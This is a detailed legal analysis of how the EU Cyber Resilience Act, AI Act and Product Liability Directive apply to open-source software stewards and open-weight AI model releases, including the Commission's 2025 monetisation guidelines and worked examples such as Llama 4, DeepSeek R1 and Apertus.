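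A steward must also cooperate with the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, when they ask for help reducing a security risk. If an authority gives reasons for its request, the steward must hand over the documented policy in a language the authority can easily understand.

A steward that takes part in developing a product must, to the extent of its involvement, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team. A foundation that only handles a project's trademarks and bank account would probably have nothing to report under this rule. If a severe incident affects the systems that a steward provides for development, such as a server that builds the software, the steward must report the incident and inform the affected users.

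Article 24 leaves unclear whether stewards must meet the same reporting deadlines as manufacturers, who must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report. It refers to the paragraphs that create the duty to notify, but not to those that set the deadlines. The deadlines may still apply, since they govern the same notifications, but their text mentions only manufacturers. Article 24 also leaves uncertain when stewards must inform users. Its wording ties this duty to incidents on the steward's development systems, but Hubert understood it to cover exploited vulnerabilities in the code. The narrower duty would suit Eclipse, which had explained that it cannot contact most of its users.

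| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the product | Assess the risks and meet the essential security requirements | Document a policy that encourages secure development |
| Known flaws | Fix them during a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter | Encourage developers to record and fix them |
| Proof | Complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE marking and keep the paperwork for at least ten years | Show the policy to authorities on request; no right to use the CE marking |
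| Exploited flaws | Report them in every product | Report them to the extent of its involvement in development |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Article 64(10) initially exempted stewards only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9. It mistakenly left out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines and covers breaches of the reporting duties. Read literally, it allowed a fine of up to €15 million for a foundation that failed to report an exploited flaw, although recital 120 stated that stewards would not be fined for any infringement. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrected the reference to "paragraphs 2 to 9", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) made the change official on 2 July 2025.

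Authorities can still order a steward that breaks the rules to take corrective action. Under recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties in place of the fines from which stewards are exempt, so enforcement will depend heavily on whether stewards cooperate.

### A library with three corporate funders

Suppose a non-profit foundation runs a library that decodes video. A camera maker, a phone maker and a cloud company each give the foundation €50,000 a year, and their employees write about half of the code. The foundation publishes a new version every three months under an open-source licence. The camera maker builds the library into a doorbell camera that it sells for €120.

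The foundation does not place the library on the market, because it charges nothing and does not use the library to sell anything else. The companies contribute money and code to the library's development, but neither these contributions nor the quarterly releases make the supply commercial on their own. If the foundation spends €140,000 a year and saves the remaining €10,000 for a future security audit, it has a surplus but no intention to profit. It does not need a CE marking for the library and is not allowed to use one.

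The foundation is very probably a steward, because it is a legal person that governs the project and keeps it going. The three companies' regular support is evidence that the library is meant for commercial products. The foundation therefore needs a security policy and must cooperate with authorities. If it also takes part in development, for example by employing the lead programmer, it must report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

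The phone maker and the cloud company have no duties under the Act for their donations or their employees' code, provided the library is not under their responsibility. The employees have no duties either. If the phone maker builds the library into its phones, it has a manufacturer's duties for the phones.

The camera maker counts as the manufacturer of the doorbell camera and is responsible for all of it, including the library. Since the library has no CE marking to rely on, the camera maker's due diligence might include looking at the library's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws and running its own tests. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the foundation, deal with the flaw in the camera and share any fix it writes. If attackers start exploiting the flaw, the camera maker must give an early warning within 24 hours, even if the foundation is reporting the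 same flaw. The camera maker's duties continue through the support period even if the foundation closes.

A change in the business model can change these results even if the code and the licence stay the same. If the foundation closed and the cloud company took over the library, publishing it for free to attract customers to its paid video service, the company would show an intention to monetise. It would then probably be the library's manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties.

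### How the foundations judged the text

The foundations were mostly relieved. Mike Milinkovich, director of the Eclipse Foundation, wrote in *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that the revision appeared to "largely exclude" the open-source community, and he welcomed the first appearance of stewards in any regulation. Van Gulik called the result "much better than most of us could have imagined" the previous summer. The Open Source Initiative thought the final text dealt with nearly all the risks it had identified for individual developers and foundations, and quoted the Python Software Foundation's view that lawmakers now had a "crisper understanding" of how open-source software works. Mirko Boehm of Linux Foundation Europe was more cautious, telling The Stack that uncertainties remained and that the Act would affect how open-source communities govern themselves.

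These organisations had lobbied for the changes and judged them before any authority had applied the text. Milinkovich still held his view when he told the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) that the Act had gone from a "near-death experience for open source" to a "workable piece of legislation". Aertsen, who had campaigned against the draft for NLnet Labs, was also pleased but thought the campaigners had been lucky, because they had noticed the proposal only after the Commission published it. He warned that open-source developers needed a better way to take part in making future EU laws.

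The foundations expected their projects to face some compliance work despite the exclusion. Milinkovich predicted that commercial users would press projects to improve their security processes. If hundreds of products contain the same library, it makes sense to do most of the compliance work once, in the project, but most projects lack the resources. He hoped that companies with new legal duties would start paying for this work, though he called this an optimistic hypothesis.

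On 2 April 2024 the Apache, Blender, Eclipse, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust foundations announced that they would write common specifications for secure software development (Eclipse Foundation, *The Open Source Community is Building Cybersecurity Processes for CRA Compliance*, 2024). They planned to start from their existing security policies, which often covered the same topics in different terms and were unevenly documented.

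The foundations wanted to influence Europe's official standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a standard written with only conventional companies in mind could make open-source components harder to use. Van Gulik expected more than forty standards. The foundations complained that the standards bodies had little experience of open source and gave its communities no way to take part, while the communities lacked the money and time to do so. The Commission responded in part. Its draft request to the standards bodies asked them to show how they had involved open-source developers, according to Aertsen's *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*.

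By September 2024 the initiative had become the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, as Milinkovich (2024) reported in *Strengthening Open Source*. NLnet Labs joined to help work out what stewards would have to do, and was still unsure whether the role fitted its own work. Hubert had asked whether it fitted the Python and Linux foundations. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft* raised a further concern for American charities, that declaring their software "intended for commercial activities" in Europe might cast doubt on their charitable tax status at home.

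Van Gulik was concerned about the categories of critical software, which face the strictest checks. They are meant for products such as firewalls and sign-on systems, but he could not tell whether they also covered the small open-source components inside those products. The Open Source Initiative wanted guidance for "digital artisans", the very small businesses Debian had worried about, which use free software in their work. It also thought the phrase "making available on the market" still needed careful interpretation.

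In his slides, Bournique quoted the recitals on commercial activity and wrote that "no one knows yet" what they mean. His best guess was that only monetising the finished product would count as commercial activity. Article 26 requires the Commission to publish guidance on the Regulation, including on how it applies to free and open-source software.

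## The AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, 2024: different tests for the same free release

Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, nine days after the deal on the Cyber Resilience Act. According to European Sources Online, they signed it on 13 June 2024. They signed the Product Liability Directive, which determines who must pay when a defective product injures someone, on 23 October 2024, the same day as the Cyber Resilience Act. All three laws depend on whether a supplier is engaged in a commercial activity, but the drafters explained the phrase differently in each. A developer who publishes one free model can therefore have duties under one law and none under another.

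### How free models came into the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal covered AI systems, meaning complete applications, but not models on their own. In December 2022 the Council added "general purpose AI systems", which could include pre-trained models and open-source software. Parliament's position of June 2023 set separate duties for "foundation models". It also exempted open-source components not supplied in a commercial transaction, but this exemption did not apply to foundation models.

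GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the policy group Open Future and two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION, objected in a joint paper the next month, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They had five requests:

- a definition of "AI component";
- confirmation that developing components together and posting them in public repositories creates no duties;
- an AI Office that works with the open-source community;
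- a research exception that allows limited testing in real-world conditions;
- duties for foundation models in proportion to their use and the way people develop them.

Some of the duties Parliament proposed would have suited a company with staff and premises better than a group of volunteers. Developers would have had to run a quality management system, involve independent experts, log the resources used in training and keep documents for ten years. Volunteers usually cannot measure the resources they use because they borrow their computing clusters. EleutherAI was an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept its documents.

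The six organisations proposed basic duties for every foundation model and heavier ones only for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded some threshold. They cited the drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, which they read as exempting non-commercial supply and placing the duties on companies that build free software into products. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the AI Act might otherwise regulate upstream projects "as if they are commercial products". According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions* (2024), the opposing concern was the security risk of making the models available to anyone.

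The final text gave the coalition more than it had requested by exempting most open-source models from technical documentation, which the coalition had accepted as a basic duty for all foundation models. Lawmakers also adopted a training-compute threshold for the heavier duties.

The coalition got less on public repositories. Parliament's text had provided that hosting a component on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule. The AI Act states only that posting a component there "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". A developer who uploads a model can rely on this to keep the open-source exemption, but it is much less useful for arguing that the model never reached the market.

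### Commercial activity and monetisation

Article 3(10) of the AI Act applies the usual product-law test to general-purpose models, so a model is made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97 lists libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. The AI Act has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals on when free software is commercial, so a model developer has only the Blue Guide's general factors to decide whether a release is commercial.

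The open-source exemption also has a commercial test. Under recital 103, AI components provided "against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exceptions for free and open-source components. Monetisation includes providing technical support or other services related to the component, including through a software platform. It also includes using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover) do not count.

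In the AI Act, "unmonetised" can't mean the same as "non-commercial". If every unmonetised model were non-commercial, it would never be on the market, its developer would have no duties as a provider, and the open-source exemption would have no duties to remove. The exemption therefore makes sense only if a developer can supply a model commercially without monetising it. A car maker that publishes a language model to impress engineers, and sells nothing connected with it, is probably doing this. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same release would normally be non-commercial, because the lack of monetisation generally settles the question there.

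Recital 103 of the AI Act closely follows the 2022 draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in referring to price, support, platforms and personal data. Lawmakers later narrowed that list in the Cyber Resilience Act, but the AI Act kept the broad version. It also made the test stricter, because any one of these factors is apparently enough to lose the exemption, whereas in the draft they were only signs that "might" characterise a commercial activity.

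The monetisation rule appears only in a recital, which weakens it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which create the exemption for models, set conditions on the licence, the public information and systemic risk, but don't mention money. A developer that sells support for a freely licensed model could argue that it meets every condition in the articles, and that a recital cannot add another. The Commission would probably reply that the recital explains the term "free and open-source", which the articles leave undefined. The Commission's reply seems slightly stronger to me, since EU courts routinely use recitals to interpret undefined terms.

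### What the exemption removes

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or, like chatbots, have transparency duties under Article 50. The Act places few duties on other systems, so the exemption removes very little. For example, a free image generator built to undress people in photographs is still subject to the prohibition that lawmakers added in 2026.

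To qualify under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which cover general-purpose models, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under recital 102, the licence may require users to credit the developer and to use the same terms if they pass the model on. A licence that allows only non-commercial research therefore does not qualify, even though its developer may be less commercial than one whose licence does.

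| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities on request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
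| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

In recital 102, lawmakers justified the exemption partly by saying that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information ensures a high level of transparency. The European Commission explains that the copyright and training-data duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. The same reasoning applies to testing, because anyone can run their own tests on published weights, but the weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it found. The coalition's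 own paper noted that, unlike most software, an AI system cannot be understood without knowing how it was trained.

The exemption therefore removes the requirement to document evaluation results, the paperwork most useful for safety, and keeps the duties that mainly protect authors and publishers. The Commission can still request information from an exempt provider, but the provider need not have prepared the documentation. If the provider is outside the EU, the Commission may also have no representative to contact.

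Critics from the open-source side consider the exemption too small. The French consultancy inno3 finds that the Act's wording interprets open source in AI narrowly, and Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

Under the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, kept this exclusion of general-purpose models and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It is hard to see how a developer whose model thousands of strangers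 have downloaded would sign an agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system with it.

### The objection about paid support

NLnet Labs and GitHub had objected to treating paid support as commercial in the draft Cyber Resilience Act, and the same objection applies to recital 103 of the AI Act. Suppose two institutes publish equally capable models under the same licence. One offers no support, while the other sells support contracts to a few hospitals and uses the money to fix faults. On a plain reading of the recital, only the second institute loses the exemption, although it is more likely to hear about problems and has the means to correct them. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act has no allowance for support sold at cost.

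The AI Act's monetisation rule is easier to defend for models that earn a lot of money. A company that sells hosting and support for its free model can afford to document it, and its customers need the documentation. A provider that loses the exemption must write documentation and perhaps appoint a representative, which costs much less than becoming a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The burden falls mainly on small projects that earn a little money. The Commission's 2025 guidelines reduce it by not counting optional paid support as monetisation, but they do not bind the courts.

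### A non-commercial model with systemic risk

Suppose a publicly funded consortium trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold for systemic risk, and publishes the weights for free. It sells no services and has no plans to. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) does not cover models with systemic risk. But the consortium could argue that the Act's duties do not apply to it in the first place, because it did not release the model as part of a commercial activity.

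The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks apply to providers. Under Article 3(3), a developer becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market, which requires a commercial activity. The consortium is not a provider if its supply is not commercial, however much compute it used. Systemic risk is a classification of models, so the Commission would not make the consortium a provider by designating its model as posing systemic risk.

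The Act also applies when someone "puts into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the deployer's first use or for the supplier's own use. That definition does not require commercial activity. The Act covers models only when they are placed on the market.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines support the opposite view, since they give a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. But the Commission still requires a case-by-case assessment, so the example is better read as showing that a model can reach the market either by download or through an API than as a ruling that every upload is commercial. The consortium could also point out that the Commission disregarded non-commercial research models when it set the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Those models were far smaller, but the Commission disregarded them because of who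 had trained them and why.

Recital 97 provides the strongest argument for including the consortium. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. If the consortium ran a public chatbot on its model in the EU, or perhaps even used the model in its own internal system there, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market. It would be odd if the consortium had duties for using the model privately but none for giving it to everyone. A court might avoid this result by reading "commercial activity" broadly, in line with the Act's aim of protecting health and safety. It could instead conclude that a recital cannot remove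 a condition that lawmakers put in an article.

The consortium might also rely on the research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Neither clearly covers a public release. A free and open-source licence has to let people use the weights for any purpose, so the licence that qualifies a smaller model for the open-source exemption also makes it harder to claim that the model exists only for research.

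Commentators disagree about how well the AI Act protects researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers did not account for researchers publishing code and models alongside papers on sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, so those who do may be liable under the Act. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, describes full or partial exemptions for models developed for research.

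On the wording alone, the consortium has the better case, provided its release is non-commercial. Few developers could show this, because a company that publishes such a model will nearly always be acting in a business-related context, and training at this scale is so expensive that most non-profits would need corporate partners or customers. The gap is therefore narrow, but a model inside it would be as dangerous as a company's model with the same capabilities.

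No court appears to have settled the question. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, which has left little time for a dispute to reach the Court of Justice. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(10) and the open-source exemption for models unchanged.

### Who pays when free software causes damage

The Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. Injured people can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Damage now includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used professionally. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

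The new Directive treats software as a product and software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. The foundations had wanted a similar exclusion in an article of the Cyber Resilience Act, but lawmakers left it in the recitals.

The Directive's recitals give a shorter list of what makes free software commercial than the AI Act does. The list includes supplying it for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, but not selling technical support. A developer that sells support for a free model would lose the AI Act exemption on a plain reading of that Act's recital 103, but might still be outside the Directive.

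Model weights do not clearly fit the exclusion. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the recital that describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. Open-weight developers often publish the weights and a short program for running them but not the training code, so a claimant could argue that such a release is not open source in this sense. The developer could reply that the weights are information rather than software, and that the Directive does not treat mere information as a product. The recitals do not resolve either argument.

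A company that builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells is liable for damage caused by a defect in that software, but the software's developer is not. Suppose a university publishes a free speech model, and a company uses it in a device that reminds patients to take their medicine. The model misreads a label, the device announces a double dose and a patient falls ill. The patient can claim from the company but not from the university. If the university had sold the model to the company, the patient could generally claim from either.

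This gives companies a reason to test free models before using them. However, the AI Act does not require developers of exempt models to give those companies the documentation that other providers must supply. A company that would be liable for a defect may therefore know less about a free model than about one it bought.

The Directive offers victims little help when no company was involved in using the model. If a fraudster downloads a non-commercial model and uses it to imitate someone's voice, the victim has no manufacturer to claim from. Even if the developer were commercial, it would be difficult to prove from a criminal's misuse that the model was defective. The victim may still be able to claim under national negligence law, but would then have to prove fault.

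### One release under the three laws

Suppose a non-profit institute in Canada publishes the weights and source code of a language model trained with 10^24 operations. It puts them on a public repository under a licence that permits any use, and it charges nothing and collects no personal data. It has released a similar model every year and knows that companies build on them. The table shows the effect of changing one fact at a time, assuming that the model counts as software under the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

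| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release as described | Not commercial, because the institute does not monetise the model; the institute may be a steward | Possibly on the market, because the releases are regular and companies use them; if so, the institute needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but no technical documentation or EU representative | The institute is not liable |
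| The institute sells optional support at a profit | Possibly commercial, with a manufacturer's full duties | Loses the exemption on a plain reading of recital 103, but keeps it under the Commission's guidelines | Unclear, because the recitals do not mention support |
| A company builds the free model into a product it sells | The company is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the model | The institute's duties stay the same; the company may have duties for its AI system | The company is liable for defects in the model; the institute is not |
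| Training used more than 10^25 operations | No change | Full systemic-risk duties if the release is commercial; probably none if it is not, though no court appears to have decided this | No change |

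## The Commission's 2025 guidelines: when a model counts as monetised

The AI Act does not define "free and open-source licence", and its rule on monetisation appears only in a recital. Developers who wanted the open-source exemption had to guess how to interpret both until 18 July 2025, when the European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models. Paragraphs 76 to 92 cover the exemption. Roughly, a developer keeps it if nobody has to pay or hand over personal data to download, run, change or share the model. The developer can still earn money from the model in other ways.

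The guidelines are not binding, but providers have good reason to follow them because the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. A provider that wrongly relied on the exemption might not have the technical documentation the AI Office can ask for.

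### What the licence has to allow

The Act requires the licence to grant rights of access, use, modification and distribution. The European Commission takes access to mean that anyone interested can obtain the model for free. The developer may add reasonable safety or security measures, such as checking users' identity, if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The developer must also promise not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Someone who modifies the model can sell the result under a closed commercial licence, unless the developer requires people to pass the model on under the same terms, which the Act allows.

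The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that start once a product has a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Under paragraph 84, a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may contain "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source does not let a licence exclude any field of use.

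Hugging Face published a guide to these rules in August 2025, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla co-wrote it, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025). The guide lists Apache 2.0, MIT and OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models, as likely to qualify.

Along with the weights, the developer must publish enough information on the model's architecture and use for other people to run and change it. The information on use must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools and instructions needed to build it into a system. This makes up for some of the documentation that an exempt developer does not have to give downstream companies. However, a developer can describe a model's weaknesses in a few lines without publishing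 the tests that revealed them.

### When a free model counts as monetised

Recital 103 of the Act treats paid technical support and other related services as monetisation. In the guidelines, the European Commission asks a narrower question, which is whether anyone must pay in return for accessing, using, modifying or distributing the model. It counts four scenarios as monetisation:

- The developer allows free academic use but charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, through dual licensing or something similar.
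- The developer charges for support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible.
- Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access to the model.
- Only the developer hosts the model, on a site where users have to pay or see paid advertisements.

In all four scenarios, someone who refuses to pay or to look at the advertisements cannot get the model or use it fully. The last scenario depends on the word "exclusively", so a developer that also uploads the weights to a public repository can keep selling access on its own site, because people can get the model elsewhere.

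The Commission treats personal data separately because it regards the protection of that data as a fundamental right and holds that nobody can treat the data as a commodity. It therefore does not call collecting personal data monetisation, but a developer still loses the exemption if people must provide such data to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The only exception is for processing that strictly serves the model's security and brings no commercial or financial gain.

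The condition applies only to data that people have to provide. A company that lets anyone download its weights without registering should keep the exemption even if it also runs a free chatbot that records conversations to train its next model, because nobody has to use the chatbot to get the weights.

Paid services do not count as monetisation if they are optional and the model remains free to obtain and use. The Commission's examples include update systems, extensions, plug-ins and premium versions of the model with advanced features. An institute that sells optional support contracts to a few hospitals therefore keeps the exemption.

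The Commission also does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation. Both parties must be microenterprises, so the exemption does not cover a three-person laboratory selling to a hospital. It is hard to find a use for the exemption even between two microenterprises, because optional services do not count as monetisation for firms of any size, and a compulsory fee would breach the separate condition that everyone can obtain the model for free, which has no exception for small firms.

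In effect, the Commission now asks what users must give up instead of asking about the developer's income. Outsiders can check this, since anyone can try to download a model and read its licence, whereas only the developer knows how much it earns from support. This test also fits the reason for the exemption, because a support contract does not make published weights any less public.

The guidelines' weakness is that recital 103 counts support and related services as monetisation whether or not customers need them. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a court might eventually follow the recital instead of the guidelines. The Commission would find it hard to justify fining a provider for following the Commission's guidelines, but after such a ruling the provider would have to write the documentation after all.

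### What changed after the April 2025 consultation

The Commission consulted the public on a preliminary text between 22 April and 22 May 2025. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* followed recital 103 closely. The developer would have had to provide the model "along with its associated services" without charge. Many companies that publish weights also sell hosting or support for the same model, so they would probably have lost the exemption.

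| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Paid support and services | Monetisation | Monetisation only if users need them to get or run the model |
| Personal data | Counts if the developer uses data collected through the model or related services, except to improve security, compatibility or interoperability | Counts if users must provide it, except strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain |
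| Permitted restrictions | Crediting the developer and keeping the same terms | Also proportionate safety terms and user verification |
| Compute above which a model is probably general-purpose | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Compute above which a modifier becomes a provider | About 3 × 10^21 operations | One third of the original model's training compute |

Nearly all the changes from the draft favour developers, with the partial exception of the rule on personal data. The final rule covers fewer developers, because it applies only to data that users must provide, but it leaves those developers narrower grounds for requiring it. A developer that required an email address to send out compatibility fixes could have defended this under the draft, but probably cannot now.

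Hugging Face answered the consultation in May 2025. In the guide that followed, Hugging Face and its co-authors welcomed the Act as "designed to facilitate or automate compliance" for researchers and open-source developers. But they were more cautious about monetisation than the final text requires. They warned that the status of a model on an open repository still depends on how else the developer earns money around its distribution or use, and they called the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question".

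The Commission has not settled that question either. It states on its AI Act Service Desk only that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market".

### Premium versions, identity checks and user limits

A developer can keep the exemption while selling a better version of its model, but not while charging companies to use the free one. For example, a company keeps the exemption if it publishes its weaker model under the Apache 2.0 licence and sells access to its stronger one. It loses the exemption if it publishes the weights of the stronger model and charges businesses to use them, even if academics can use them for free.

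This is a reasonable definition of open source, because everyone has the same rights over the weaker model. But it is a poor guide to who makes money, since both companies use a free release to sell a model. The company that loses the exemption may also have let independent researchers learn more, by letting them examine the weights of the model its customers use.

Premium versions raise a further problem because the European Commission treats everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the main stage of training, on a large body of data) as a single model. A free edition with public weights and a premium edition with private weights are therefore one model if they come from the same run. Paragraph 88, which permits premium versions, does not specify whether the exemption covers both. I think it should cover only the free edition, because Article 53(2) requires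 public weights. The provider would then have to document the premium edition, and much of that documentation would describe training that the two editions share.

The rule against dual licensing could also catch more than the Commission seems to have intended. Software companies often use the term for offering a program to everyone, including businesses, under a licence that requires people who distribute changed versions to publish their changes. They then sell another licence to customers who want to keep their changes private. Commercial use is free, and the Commission accepts licences that require redistribution under the same terms. A model released this way should qualify, although a cautious lawyer might worry about the label.

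Identity checks are a harder case. Paragraph 79 allows a developer to verify users, but verification normally means collecting a name, an email address or an employer, and paragraph 87 treats compulsory collection of personal data like a price. The developer therefore has to rely on the exception for the model's security. But checking names to keep out people who might misuse the model protects the public, which is not obviously the same as protecting the model. The two paragraphs are consistent only if "security" includes preventing misuse, and the Commission would probably accept this reading for a developer that uses the data for nothing else. A developer that also used the data to send marketing emails would lose the exemption.

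The checks would achieve little anyway, because a qualifying licence lets everyone redistribute the model. A single verified user can lawfully post the weights on another site that has no checks, and the developer would know little about who downloads them there.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can forbid people to design biological weapons with the model and still qualify as open-source, but it cannot require a company with hundreds of millions of users to ask for permission. This is presumably because a limit on user numbers protects the developer's business from large competitors, whereas a ban on weapons protects the public. That is usually right. But the Act treats some models as posing systemic risk partly because of their reach, so a developer could argue that it wants to talk to very large deployers for safety reasons. Paragraph 83 lists limits based on user numbers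 as disqualifying and makes no exception for that argument.

The line between a safety term and an ordinary restriction is also unclear. A ban on attacking power stations would pass easily, while a ban on gambling apps or on criticising the developer would not. Many developers attach long acceptable-use policies to their models, and if a policy mixes both kinds of term, one disproportionate clause could disqualify the whole model from the exemption. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* advises that acceptable-use restrictions generally disqualify a licence, and mentions proportionate safety terms as a possible exception.

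### Four releases under the rules

Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a company to request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Very few companies are that large, but the clause still matches the Commission's example of a restriction based on user numbers, so Llama 4 does not qualify. The Hugging Face guide reaches the same result for the smaller Llama 3-8B.

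Llama 4's acceptable-use policy also withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. Companies elsewhere may still build the models into products for European users. The policy is incompatible with a right of access for everyone. It also makes it unclear whether Meta has placed the models on the EU market at all. Under paragraph 59, a developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider if it has clearly excluded the EU market, including for products that other companies build with the model. The company that brings such a product to Europe then becomes the model's provider. Meta has not excluded such products, so it probably remains the provider, without the exemption.

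In 2024 the French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a research licence. Businesses that wanted to run the model themselves had to buy a commercial licence. The release fails the licence conditions because it limits use to non-commercial research, and the Commission also counts this kind of dual licensing as monetisation. Neither failure matters much, because models above the threshold for systemic risk cannot use the open-source exemption, and the Hugging Face guide gives Mistral Large 2 as an example of such a model. A university that published a small model under a similar licence would not qualify for the exemption either, although it could more plausibly argue that it had not supplied the model commercially.

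DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and sells access to its models through an API. The licence allows any use, and the paid service is optional because anyone can download the weights elsewhere. R1 therefore passes, as long as it does not pose systemic risk. The EU AI Office gives a rule of thumb for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with about 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. R1's additional training would have to triple that figure to reach the threshold. Under the April draft, DeepSeek would probably have lost the exemption because its paid API is a service associated with the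 model.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, publishing the weights under Apache 2.0 along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It easily meets the licence and monetisation conditions. Because its developers are in Switzerland, outside the EU, the exemption also spares them from appointing a representative there. Such a project would most likely fail the conditions if it required users to give their names and affiliations before downloading the model and used that information for anything beyond security.

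The exemption gives the developers of R1 and Apertus the same relief, although DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. Under the Commission's test, developers benefit from publishing weights under a permissive licence but gain nothing further by also publishing data, code or test results.

The compliance deadlines also differ. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek released these models before the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, so they have until 2 August 2027 to comply with whatever duties apply to them. According to the European Commission, the 2027 deadline can also cover a new release that the same provider develops from an older pre-training run, even if the provider markets it as a new model. Apertus came out a month after the rules began to apply, so its developers, if they are providers at all, already need a copyright policy and a training summary.

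### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most people who work with open-weight models modify them, usually by training them further on a small amount of specialised data. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough threshold is a modification that uses a third of the original training compute.

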